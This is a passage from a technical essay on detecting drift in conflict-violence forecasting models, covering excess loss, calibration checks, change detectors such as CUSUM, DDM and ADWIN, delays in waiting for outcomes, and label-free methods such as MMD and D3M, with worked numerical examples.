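| Change | Base rate | Model's expected Brier score | Correct model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0 |
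| Protests spread to half of all months | 16% | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Label shift | 16% | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.0104 |
| Violence in protest months falls to 5% | 2.6% | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

When protests spread, the model's score gets twice as bad because there are more months in which the outcome is hard to predict. An operator watching the score would probably conclude that the model had failed and order a new one, which would issue the same forecasts. When protest months become safer, the score improves by about a third, so the shift counts as benign. But an aid agency that relied on the model would prepare for violence in protest months six times as often as it should.

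Comparing scores at the same base rate doesn't help. Under the two changes that raise the base rate to 16%, the model that is too low everywhere scores 0.106, better than the 0.115 of the model that is exactly right.

A higher loss matters to users whatever its cause. If forecasts have become less certain, people should rely on them less. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also accepts any bounded loss the user chooses, so the problem is using a raw score. But checking whether the model has gone wrong requires a different quantity.

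### Excess loss

The last column of the table gives that quantity, which is the loss beyond what a correct model would incur on the same cases. For the Brier score, it is the average of the error term (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is now the true chance given the features. When the chance of violence in protest months falls to 5%, the forecast is 25 percentage points too high in those months, which are a fifth of the total, so the excess loss is 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125.

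Drift is harmful, in this sense, when it raises the excess loss, whether the inputs or the relation changed. If the chance of violence in protest months fell from 30% to 27%, that would be concept drift, but the excess loss would be only 0.00018. An input shift can do substantial harm if it makes cases that the model already predicted badly more common. Suppose 1% of months follow a coup, and the model gives them a 30% chance of violence when the true figure is 60%. That error adds 0.0009 to the average loss. If such months rose to 20% of the total, it would add 0.018, more than the concept drift in the table, although the relation between coups and violence had not changed.

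The correct model must use the same features as the model under test. A forecaster who knew where the government was sending troops would have beaten the model by 0.0125 before the change, because 30% was 25 points too low for half of the protests and 25 points too high for the others. After the troops stay home, that forecaster still beats the model by 0.0125, so the comparison does not reveal the drift. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the general result that how much of a loss counts as unavoidable depends on the information the forecaster is allowed to use.

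Operators have to approximate excess loss because they can't observe *q*. Each month in a given country happens only once, and it is either violent or not. The average score doesn't reveal *q* either. As Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Beyond calibration*, a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible model of an uncertain outcome or from a poor model of a predictable one.

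One way to approximate the excess is to check calibration by group. The operator sorts past forecasts into groups, compares each group's average forecast with the share of cases in which violence followed, and averages the squared gaps, weighted by group size. In the example, grouping by protest and calm months gives exactly the true excess, 0.0125, if there is enough data. With all months in a single group, the average forecast is 7.6% and the observed share is 2.6%, so the result is only 0.0025, a fifth of the true excess.

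Errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, so the method gives a lower limit on the total error. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the gap for every group is zero but the forecasts are still wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tighten the limit by dividing cases that received the same forecast into regions with similar features. Forecasts of 70% might look perfect overall yet cover one region where the event happens 60% of the time and another where it happens 80% of the time. The team found such hidden errors in standard image and language models, notably on data unlike the training data.

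Finer groups hide less but contain fewer cases. If an operator has seen only ten protest months and a forecast of 30% is correct for each, there is still about a 15% chance that no more than one of them turned violent. Such chance gaps also inflate the estimate, because they are all positive once squared.

Another approach is to score a reference forecast on the same cases and subtract its loss from the model's. Uncertainty in the outcomes adds the same expected loss to both, so it cancels on average, leaving the model's excess loss minus the reference's. If the reference forecast for protest months is 10% when the truth is 5%, the difference is 0.012, close to the model's true excess loss of 0.0125. A reference that developers fitted to the same old data may still forecast 30%, and then the difference is zero. A small difference can therefore mean that both forecasts are good or that both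 are out of date.

An operator can also compare a model's actual score with the score it would get if its probabilities were right. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested this comparison for the AUC on simulated patients. In one simulation, the AUC stayed at 0.92 in a new population, but a correct model would have reached 0.96 because the patients were more varied. In another, the AUC fell to 0.88 even though the model was still correct, because the patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

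Comparing the Brier score implied by a model's probabilities with its actual score uses real outcomes, so it avoids the circularity of estimating performance from the probabilities alone. The check works well in the protest example. After protests spread, the expected and actual scores are both 0.115. After protest months become safer, the expected score is 0.058 and the actual score is 0.038. Although the actual score is better, a gap that large is a warning. But the check can miss errors that offset each other, and with the Brier score it cannot detect errors in forecasts of 50%, which score 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

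## Detecting drift from forecast errors

A gap between a model's actual score and the score its probabilities imply is a warning, and a drift detector is a rule for deciding when the gap is large enough to justify an alarm. It monitors a stream of numbers, such as the error of each forecast once its outcome is known, and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed. Its false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm.

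Suppose a model forecasts a 2% chance that a new conflict will break out in each of 190 countries in the coming month, and 2% is correct. The true chance then doubles to 4% everywhere, but the model keeps forecasting 2%. Its squared error is 0.96 when a conflict breaks out and 0.0004 when none does, so the errors are practically a record of outbreaks. An average of 3.8 conflicts break out each month before the change and 7.6 after it. Detectors differ widely in how soon they would detect the change.

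### Adding up small excesses

One large error is weak evidence against a model, but many slightly large errors in a row add up. The British statistician Ewan Page built on this idea in 1954, when he designed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, for industrial inspection. The operator needs to know the usual average error μ and chooses an allowance *k*, often half the increase worth detecting. After each new error xₜ, the operator updates a running sum:

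Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

While the model is sound, the sum changes by an average of −*k* per step before the floor at zero is applied, so it keeps returning to zero. If the average error rises by more than *k*, the sum climbs, and it triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold *h*. Without the floor, the sum would fall far below zero during a long period of good forecasts, which would delay the alarm when errors later rose.

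An operator who can state the probabilities before and after the change can use a better step, the logarithm of the ratio of the new observation's probability after the change to its probability before. In the example, an outbreak is twice as likely after the change, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A country-month without an outbreak is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.021. With 190 countries, the sum rises in months with six or more outbreaks and falls otherwise. Ignoring the floor, it falls by an average of 1.2 a month before the doubling and rises by an average of 1.5 a month after it.

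An operator can choose the CUSUM alarm threshold *h* to give a desired average time between false alarms. The usual calculations for this assume that observations are independent, and they are accurate only if the assumed error distribution is right.

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant for operators who don't know the usual average. It replaces μ with x̄ₜ, the average of all errors so far, and adds up the differences:

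mₜ = (x₁ − x̄₁ − δ) + … + (xₜ − x̄ₜ − δ)

Here δ is a small allowance. The test raises an alarm when mₜ is more than a threshold λ above its lowest value so far. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as CUSUM's floor. After a change, the running average moves towards the new level, so the differences from it shrink. If the change comes soon after monitoring begins, the average can catch up before the sum reaches λ, and the test may never raise an alarm. The test has no general guarantee about false alarms, and operators usually set λ by trial on past data.

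### Comparing recent errors with earlier ones

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) works on forecasts that are simply right or wrong. In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, started from the idea that a model which keeps learning from a stable stream should make fewer errors over time, so a clear rise suggests that the stream has changed. After *i* forecasts, let pᵢ be the share that were wrong. Its standard deviation, if errors are independent, is

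sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

The method stores the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when their sum was lowest, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ. It then uses two thresholds:

- Warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- Drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the software starts saving new cases. If the error rate falls back, the software treats the warning as false. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the software trains a new model on the saved cases.

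Gama and colleagues attach confidence levels of 95% and 99% to the thresholds, but these apply to a single check. DDM checks after every forecast, so the error rate has many opportunities to cross a threshold by chance, and they prove no bound on how often that happens. DDM did well in their tests. On one artificial dataset, a neural network's final error rate was 1.9% with DDM and 48.9% without it. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree using DDM got 19.9% of the final week's price movements wrong, compared with 23.5% for a tree trained on all the data. DDM also raised no alarm on census data from a single date, where nothing should have changed. But each artificial dataset had equal numbers of the two outcomes, and in several of them the change reversed the correct answers, which is much easier to detect than gradual change in a rare outcome.

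ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, spares the operator from choosing how far back to look. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data set the length of the window. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, all between 0 and 1, and considers the ways to cut it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least a threshold ε, it drops old values and treats the cut as a change. Otherwise the window grows. The basic threshold is

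ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m)

where *n* is the number of values in the window, *m* is n₀n₁/n, and δ is a confidence parameter that the operator chooses. The threshold falls as the two parts get longer, so a small change becomes detectable once enough data have accumulated on both sides of it.

If the values are independent and their average has stayed constant throughout the window, the chance that ADWIN cuts the window at a given step is at most δ. If the true averages of two parts of the window differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN shortens the window with probability at least 1 − δ. DDM lacks such guarantees. The first guarantee covers only a single step, so a δ of 0.002 would permit two false alarms in every thousand steps, although ADWIN usually raises far fewer because its threshold is set conservatively.

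In *AdaptLSTM*, Miao, Yang and Cai (2026) predicted the load on Alibaba's servers and introduced artificial shifts into the test data, such as multiplying the inputs by 1.5 halfway through. Over 301 steps, ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms in eight trials, and Page-Hinkley raised between zero and five. The researchers blame a mismatch between continuous errors and methods designed for right-or-wrong answers. That is a fair explanation for DDM, but the short test is part of the explanation for ADWIN, because with 150 values on each side and the loosest setting they tried, its basic threshold is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. ADWIN's silence is harder to explain on their more volatile dataset, where a fixed model's error after a sudden shift was far above normal. The team was also promoting a rival detector, which behaves more like an update schedule than an alarm. It fired 42 times in a trial with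 one sudden shift because it reacts to any rise of the recent average error above its earlier level.

### Testing against the model's past record

Economists approached the problem through the gap between how well a model fits its training data and how well it forecasts afterwards. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, which a journal published in final form in 2009, define the surprise loss of a forecast as its loss minus the model's average loss on the data used to fit it. A forecast breakdown is a surprise loss that is positive on average. For *n* forecasts, the test statistic is

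t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂

where σ̂ estimates how much the surprise losses vary, allowing for the resemblance between neighbouring months. At the 5% level, a value above 1.645 counts as a breakdown.

Allowing for dependence makes a large difference. Suppose a model's monthly loss has averaged 0.01 above its fitted level over 36 months, and monthly surprise losses have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the months are independent, the statistic is 6 × 0.01/0.03 = 2.0, which indicates a breakdown. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring months and halves with each further month of separation, the correct σ̂ is about 1.7 times as large and the statistic is 1.15, which is too small to indicate a breakdown.

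Giacomini and Rossi's test assumes less about independence than CUSUM, DDM or ADWIN do. It allows dependence between observations as long as that dependence fades with time, and it allows the distribution of the features to change. However, its guarantee is approximate and holds only when both the fitting period and the forecasting period are long. Overfitting also produces surprise losses, even when the world is stable. Giacomini and Rossi offer a correction, but their theory covers models with a fixed number of parameters. For a random forest, losses on held-out years are a more sensible starting point.

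A breakdown doesn't prove that the relation the model learned has changed. Giacomini and Rossi show that larger random shocks can also produce one, just as more frequent protests raised the raw Brier score of a model that was still correct. When they applied their test to a standard model of American inflation, they found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to inflation's volatility and to changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, adds that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The usual version of the test also detects only losses that are too high, so it would miss a drop in danger that improved the score, though a two-sided version would detect it.

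To check whether the relation has changed, an operator can give a detector an estimate of excess loss instead of the raw score. The outcome minus the forecast is also useful, because it averages zero for a calibrated model and shows the direction of the error.

The breakdown test is meant to be run once on a record. If a team ran a test at the 5% level on each month's new forecasts, and the months were independent, the team would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Over a long enough period, a false alarm would be practically certain.

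Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method for a team that checks continuously. It compares two cautious estimates:

1. From held-out data, the software computes an upper bound on the model's original expected loss.
2. As each outcome arrives, it updates a lower bound on the expected loss since deployment.
3. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance the operator has chosen.

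The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The operator can therefore check after every forecast and stop at any alarm. If the loss never rises beyond the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. This guarantee is much stronger than ADWIN's, which limits the chance of a false alarm only at each step.

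The method requires the loss to stay within fixed limits, as the Brier score does, and the observations to be independent. They don't have to come from the same distribution, so the method allows for gradual drift. In a test on handwritten digits, shifting the images slightly consistently and seriously harmed a neural network's performance, even though this arguably looks like the mildest change to a person. The alarm responded to the network's errors and mostly did not go off for changes that looked worse but did less damage.

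In the version for gradual drift, the method tracks the average expected loss since deployment, so a long period of low loss delays the alarm. If a model's loss is 0.10 for five years and then rises to 0.20, and the tolerance is 0.05, the average takes another five years just to reach 0.15, the level at which an alarm becomes justified.

Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a standard remedy of starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. Some tests then use only recent losses, but the lifetime guarantee is replaced by an average of at least 1/δ observations between false alarms. With a δ of 0.002, that is 500 observations, less than three months of data from 190 countries. Guaranteeing an average of ten years would require a δ of about 0.00004, and each test would then need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence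 sequences* (2023) develops another detector for harmful shifts and shows that its expected delay is shorter for larger rises in loss.

### Rare outbreaks

ADWIN's threshold shows why a method with good guarantees can be nearly useless for conflict. Take a window of 1,000 country-months, cut into two halves of 500, with δ at 0.002. Then *m* is 250, and

ε = √(ln(2,000,000)/500) = 0.17

ADWIN would detect a change only if the share of country-months with an outbreak rose from 2% to at least 19%. It could not detect a fall, because even a drop to zero is only two percentage points.

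The basic formula makes no use of the fact that a rare event varies little from one observation to the next. Bifet and Gavaldà's other threshold does, through the variance σ² of the values in the window:

ε = √(2σ² ln(2n/δ) / m) + 2 ln(2n/δ) / 3m

With outbreaks in 2% of country-months in the older half and 4% in the newer, σ² is 0.029 and the threshold is 0.094. That is much lower than 0.17 but still almost five times the difference of 0.02. The second term, which does not depend on the variance, is 0.037 and so exceeds the difference by itself. Because the variance grows with the outbreak rate, the rate would have to rise from 2% to about 15% for the difference to exceed the threshold.

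More data lower the thresholds, but slowly. If the rate doubles to 4% after ten years at 2%, the variance-based threshold falls to 0.02, the size of the change, about 18 months later. The basic threshold never falls that low, however long the 4% period lasts, because *m* cannot exceed the 22,800 country-months in the older part.

DDM has the opposite weakness at the start of a stream. If the first 30 forecasts contain no errors, pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ are both zero, and by the method's formulas the next error is enough to declare drift. If each outbreak counts as an error and the chance of one is 2% per country-month, the first 30 country-months will contain no outbreak about 55% of the time. A longer trial period before monitoring begins reduces the problem, but DDM averages its error rate over the whole record, so a very long stable record makes it slow to detect drift. In the example, it would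 need about a year to declare drift after ten stable years, assuming pₘᵢₙ was the true 2%.

Sequential tracking is limited by the same shortage of information. When the risk doubles, the model's expected Brier score rises by 0.019, from 0.020 to 0.039. With 1,000 held-out forecasts and a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, split equally between the two bounds, the upper bound on the original loss is 0.043 above its estimate under the simplest formula. That margin is more than twice the rise, even before accounting for the lower bound and the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that adapt to the variance, but these must also allow for the possibility that the sample contained unusually few outbreaks.

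### Speed against false alarms

Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how short the delay of any detector can be. His result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of a change one observation provides on average once the change has happened. For an event whose probability goes from *p* to *q*, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is also the average upward step of the CUSUM based on the two probabilities. If *q* equals *p*, the divergence is zero, and no amount of data will separate the two. Lorden proved that for long false-alarm intervals the best achievable delay is roughly

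ln(false-alarm interval) / D

Both are counted in observations, and the delay is for a change that comes at the worst possible moment. CUSUM achieves this delay when the operator knows both probabilities and the observations are independent.

A rise from 2% to 4% gives a divergence of 0.0079. With 190 countries, one false alarm in ten years is one per 22,800 country-months, and the natural logarithm of 22,800 is 10.03. The formula gives a delay of about 1,265 country-months, or 6.7 months across all 190 countries.

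That figure is too pessimistic. The formula becomes exact only as the false-alarm interval grows without limit, and ten years is short when each country-month contains so little information. Even a crude detector that raises an alarm in any month with ten or more outbreaks does better. If countries are independent, such a month occurs about once in 16 years at the old risk, and after an average of 4.3 months at the new one. A CUSUM set for one false alarm in ten years would need about three months to detect the change. At the threshold of 10.03 that the formula implies, the CUSUM's false alarms would be more than a thousand years apart.

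These are approximate delays for the doubling, if it follows ten years at 2%:

| Detector | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM set for a rise from 2% to 4% | One in 10 years | 3 months |
| Ten or more outbreaks in a month | One in 16 years | 4 months |
| DDM | No set interval | 12 months |
| ADWIN, variance-based, δ = 0.002 | At most a 0.2% chance at each step | 18 months |
| ADWIN, basic, δ = 0.002 | At most a 0.2% chance at each step | Average gap never reaches the threshold |

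CUSUM performs well partly because the operator has specified the kind of change to detect. DDM and ADWIN do not need that information, and CUSUM might do no better than they do if the operator guessed wrong. The rows also have different false-alarm rates, so they are not a ranking of the methods.

Lorden's formula is more reliable for estimating how the delay changes with the operator's choices. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about a month and a half, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the interval between them. The size of the change in risk affects the delay far more. If the risk rose only half as much, from 2% to 3%, the divergence would be 0.0022 and the formula would give a delay of almost 24 months instead of 6.7.

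The formula doesn't work for a single country. With one observation a month and one false alarm every ten years, it gives a detection delay of 604 months, about 50 years. An alarm that went off at random every ten years would "detect" the change sooner, so a few decades of data from one country must be too little for the formula to apply. The delay can instead be calculated directly. Here, a simple CUSUM amounts to an alarm whenever a country has two outbreaks within 34 months. It would raise a false alarm about once every 12.5 years and take almost five years to detect the doubling. That is better than chance, but by then users would learn little from the alarm.

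Fast detection depends on pooling data from 190 countries and treating them as independent, which they are not. A regional war, a jump in food prices or the withdrawal of a peacekeeping power can raise the risk in many countries at once, and fighters and refugees cross borders.

Even weak dependence between countries can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the risk still averages 2% but rises and falls from month to month in all countries together, so that outbreaks in any two countries have a correlation of 0.01. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such variation, months with ten or more outbreaks come once in 16 months instead of once in 16 years. To return to about one false alarm in 12 years, the operator must raise the threshold from ten outbreaks to 16, which increases the average delay in detecting a doubling of the risk from four months to 16. Shared shocks that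 last several months would cause even more false alarms with CUSUM, because it adds successive bad months together as if each were independent evidence.

An operator can avoid assuming that countries are independent by treating each month's total as one observation and estimating from past months how much these totals vary. Giacomini and Rossi's σ̂ accounts for dependence over time in a similar way. But ten years of data then provide only 120 observations, which may not include a once-in-a-generation shock.

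### Waiting for outcomes

All of these delays are counted from when outcomes become available. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, point out that methods for adapting to drift generally assume that each outcome arrives immediately after the forecast. They measure label delay as a ratio to the duration of the change, and in their artificial data this ratio goes up to 2. For a 36-month forecast and a change that takes a year, the ratio is at least 3, so the change ends long before the first forecast made under the new conditions can be scored.

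If a fault enters VIEWS's features in January 2025, the first 36-month forecasts it spoils can't be scored until early 2028, and CUSUM would raise an alarm only after several more months of scores. In the meantime, the system would have issued three years of faulty long-range forecasts. Wang and You (2026), in *DT-GOL*, call the period when new conditions have begun but outcomes still reflect the old ones the "blind adaptation zone". They argue that retraining during this period can do harm because the model continues to learn from cases that no longer resemble the present.

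How long a problem stays hidden depends on what has changed. If violence became more common everywhere in January 2025, forecasts made for that month three years earlier would fail at once, and a detector could start to register the change as soon as UCDP published its figures. The full 36-month wait applies to faults that affect only new forecasts, such as a broken data feed or a bad refit. An alarm based on errors in old forecasts also applies to the model that issued them, which the developers may have replaced two or three times since.

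In some fields, operators can shorten the wait by requesting outcomes. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes a method that first tests for change without outcomes and requests them only when that test suggests a change. In the paper's experiments, the method outperformed DDM while using far fewer outcomes. It suits tasks such as sorting documents, where an expert can supply the correct answer on demand, but it can't shorten the wait when forecasting a future month's death toll, because that outcome doesn't exist yet.

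An outbreak can be confirmed as soon as it happens, but a twelve-month forecast of peace can be confirmed only at the end of the year. A detector that used outcomes as they arrived would therefore receive only outbreaks at first and would probably raise a false alarm. Operators must either wait for the full year or compare the early outbreaks with the number the model implied for those months.

Most systems that forecast far ahead also make short-range forecasts, which can reveal some faults much sooner. VIEWS forecasts next month as well as the month three years away, and the near forecasts can be scored provisionally within weeks. If a feed of battle deaths breaks and both forecasts rely on it, the one-month errors should reveal the fault almost three years before the 36-month errors can. The same holds for a change in how UCDP counts deaths, or for any other fault in a part the two forecasts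 share.

Short-range errors are a poor substitute for long-range errors when the two forecasts depend on different things. Next month's violence closely resembles this month's, so a one-month forecast can do well using only recent deaths. A three-year forecast depends more on slow-moving conditions, such as whether a peace agreement will last. The relation between those conditions and war could change with hardly any effect on one-month errors. Many forecasters, including Giacomini and Rossi, also fit a separate model for each horizon, so the one-month model can remain sound when the 36-month model does not.

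Even when both horizons depend on the same quantity, the short-range error can be too small to notice. Suppose a model uses a 97% chance that a war will continue into the next month, and the true chance falls to 95%. The one-month forecast is off by two percentage points, an excess loss of 0.0004. Over 36 months the difference compounds. The forecast chance that the war continues without a break is 33%, the true chance is 16%, and the excess loss is 0.031, almost 80 times as large.

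The substitution can also cause false alarms, because a brief flare-up may ruin several one-month forecasts without changing the three-year outlook. Before relying on short-range errors, developers can check in past data whether the 36-month forecasts also did badly in periods when the one-month forecasts did. But a 20-year record contains fewer than seven separate 36-month periods, so it is easier to show that short-range errors are a bad substitute than to confirm that they are a good one.

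## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

Label-free methods look for drift using only a model's inputs and outputs, which are available as soon as it issues a forecast. For a 36-month forecast, they can raise an alarm years before the outcome is known. They detect some kinds of drift quickly but cannot detect others.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest approach tests one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works out what share of the old cases, and what share of the new ones, fall at or below each possible value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If *n* old cases and *m* new ones are independent and come from the same distribution, only 5% of the time will the gap exceed about

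1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

This threshold is 0.10 when comparing one month of data from 190 countries with the ten years before. If 30% of countries used to have inflation above 10%, that share would have to reach about 40% to cause an alarm.

Operators usually have many features to test. If they tested each of conflictforecast.org's 15 news topics at the 5% level, and the topics were independent, they would have a 54% chance each month of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which keeps the overall chance below 5% but raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.13. Testing features separately also misses changes in how they combine. If protests used to accompany high food prices and now accompany low ones, each feature's distribution may be unchanged.

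Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole samples instead. It needs a kernel, a function *k* that gives a number near 1 for two very similar cases and near 0 for two very different ones. For old cases x and x′ and new cases z and z′, it is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(x, z)

If both samples come from the same distribution, cases resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance can produce, the software shuffles the cases between the two samples many times and recalculates. The test will detect very little if the kernel treats nearly all countries as similar, or nearly all as different.

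A third approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The software mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on part of the mixture and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 53% or higher on 1,000 test cases would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The classifier can also show which features distinguish the new cases from the old.

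Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared these approaches on images in *Failing Loudly* (2019). They got the best results by testing the outputs of an already trained image classifier rather than the images. Testing outputs ignores changes that don't affect the model's forecasts. But it still only tests whether something has changed, and later work has concentrated on whether the change makes the model worse.

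### Estimating the harm without outcomes

If operators are willing to assume a label shift, they can estimate the new base rate from the model's warnings. Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed the method in 2018. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. Suppose a model used to warn in 60% of the months that turned out violent and in 5% of the others. It now warns in 16% of all months. If the 60% and 5% still hold, the new base rate *q* must satisfy

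0.60q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.16

so *q* is 20%. With more than two outcomes, the software solves a set of such equations. The estimate is reliable only if the model tells the outcomes apart fairly well. Here an error of one percentage point in the share of warnings shifts the estimate by about two points, but if the model had warned in only 10% of violent months, it would shift it by 20.

The method can fail badly when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the base rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but armed groups have also changed their behaviour, so that the model now warns in only 30% of violent months. It then warns in 10% of all months, and the equation gives a base rate of 9%, so the operator would conclude that violence had become slightly rarer.

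Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. The plain version uses the average confidence as the estimate, which is too high if the model is overconfident. A refinement sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's known accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above that cut-off as the estimate. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) tested both on 95 batches of images with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. The refinement was off by 6 percentage points on average and the plain version by 23. Both depend on confidence falling when accuracy falls, the circularity Solozobov objects to.

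Disagreement between models is another possible sign of trouble. Two models that fit the old data equally well will mostly agree on familiar cases. On unfamiliar ones each extrapolates in its own way, and when they give different answers at least one is wrong. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, build a detector called D3M on this idea:

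1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer gives a distribution over possible scores for each case instead of a single score. The software can therefore draw many alternative predictions, all roughly compatible with the training data.
2. From held-out old data, the software draws 1,000 batches. For each batch it draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, works out how often each set disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the highest rate.
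3. After deployment, it does the same for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above, say, 90% of the rates from the old data.

With that setting, each batch has about a 10% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The operator doesn't need to keep the training data, which helps in hospitals, where privacy rules may forbid storing it.

Nguyen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an idealised version of the detector that searches every model with a low error on the old data. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on new cases than on old ones, the false-alarm rate stays close to 10%. If the highest disagreement rate is greater on new cases, the detector will very probably raise an alarm once it has seen enough new cases. But a harmful shift does not always increase the highest disagreement rate. When it doesn't,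 the detection rate stays about as low as the false-alarm rate, however much data arrives. This is more likely when the deployed model is poorly trained, because some equally poor models will already disagree with it often on the old data.

The theory also assumes that the same inputs have the same correct answer before and after the shift, so it does not cover concept drift. Even under that assumption, an alarm does not prove harm. The paper's proof that an alarm implies harm requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation between the old and new inputs. Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so once the inputs have shifted, its probability cannot rise by twice that amount and the condition never holds. The paper does prove the converse, that a rise in the error rate implies more disagreement,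 as long as the correct rule is among the models searched. Disagreement shows that the old data do not determine the correct answers for the new cases, but the deployed model may still be right about them.

The practical version of D3M also has a problem with uncertain outcomes, because it draws each alternative answer at random according to the model's probabilities. About 30% of the draws will contradict a forecast of 30%, even if 30% is exactly right. In the earlier example, where protests spread but the model needed no correction, average disagreement would double from about 8% to 16%, and with a few hundred cases D3M would almost certainly raise an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues would count that alarm as correct because they define deterioration as a rise in the error rate, but an operator deciding whether to replace the model would count it as false.

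The experiments cover three shifts known to make models worse: heart patients from other hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. These are the detection rates for batches of 50 cases, with a false-alarm setting of 10%:

| Method | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
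| Classifier telling old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, retrains models on every new batch and needs the original training data. On the photographs, the methods that only compare distributions did no better than chance or only slightly better, while both disagreement methods detected most of the batches. With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of batches in all three tests.

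These figures somewhat overstate D3M's performance. The researchers chose its settings partly for their high detection rates, and choosing them this way requires examples of harmful shift that an operator may not have. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%. D3M's results for the heart patients still varied widely from run to run.

A test on hospital records is closer to real use. The team trained a model to predict death within 14 days using admissions up to mid-2017, then tested it on later admissions, up to 2021. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups with growing shares of patients over 85, performance fell and every method detected the shift. About 0.8% of the younger patients died and 7.8% of the older ones, so even a correct model would probably have made more errors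 on the older group.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

None of these methods shows whether the world or the data pipeline has changed. In the music-streaming test by Leest and colleagues, reweighting old cases gave poor estimates when record matching had failed. Another method, optimal transport, pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome, which makes sense if only the way data is recorded has changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score was off by 0.05 when record matching failed, but by 0.41 when behaviour changed. When both happened at once, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, compared with 0.06 for assuming that nothing had changed.

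Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce both changes on old cases whose outcomes are known:

1. Engineers' logs show how often each fault occurs in the new data. The software imposes the same faults on the old cases at the same rate, and fills any gaps the way the live pipeline does.
2. It reweights the old cases so that the features the faults did not affect are distributed as they are in the new data.
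3. It runs the model on these altered cases and scores the forecasts against the known outcomes. That gives an estimate of current performance. Repeating the test without one of the faults shows how much repairing it would help.

In experiments with simulated faults added to real datasets, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. The main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. Conflict forecasters could use the method when a fault hides a real change. If protests doubled while a failing news feed missed half of them, the recorded number would stay the same, and the fault would appear only in the log.

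The reweighting step assumes that cases with the same unaffected features still have the same mix of other features and outcomes. If armed groups have begun to react differently to the same conditions, the old outcomes no longer apply, and the method will give the wrong score even though it reproduces the new inputs.

### When the inputs stay the same

Suppose a rebel group attacks in 40% of months with high food prices and in 10% of other months. Prices are high half the time, and a model has learned both rates. A new commander then decides to attack mainly when food is cheap and easy to stockpile, so the two rates swap. The group attacks as often as before, and prices and protest counts follow their usual pattern. But the model's expected Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.255, which is worse than the 0.188 expected from forecasting 25% every month.

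No label-free detector can discover this from prices and protests. The argument has two premises:

1. The detector uses only the inputs X. This includes the model's forecasts, its confidence and its disagreement with other fixed models, because the software calculates all of them from X.
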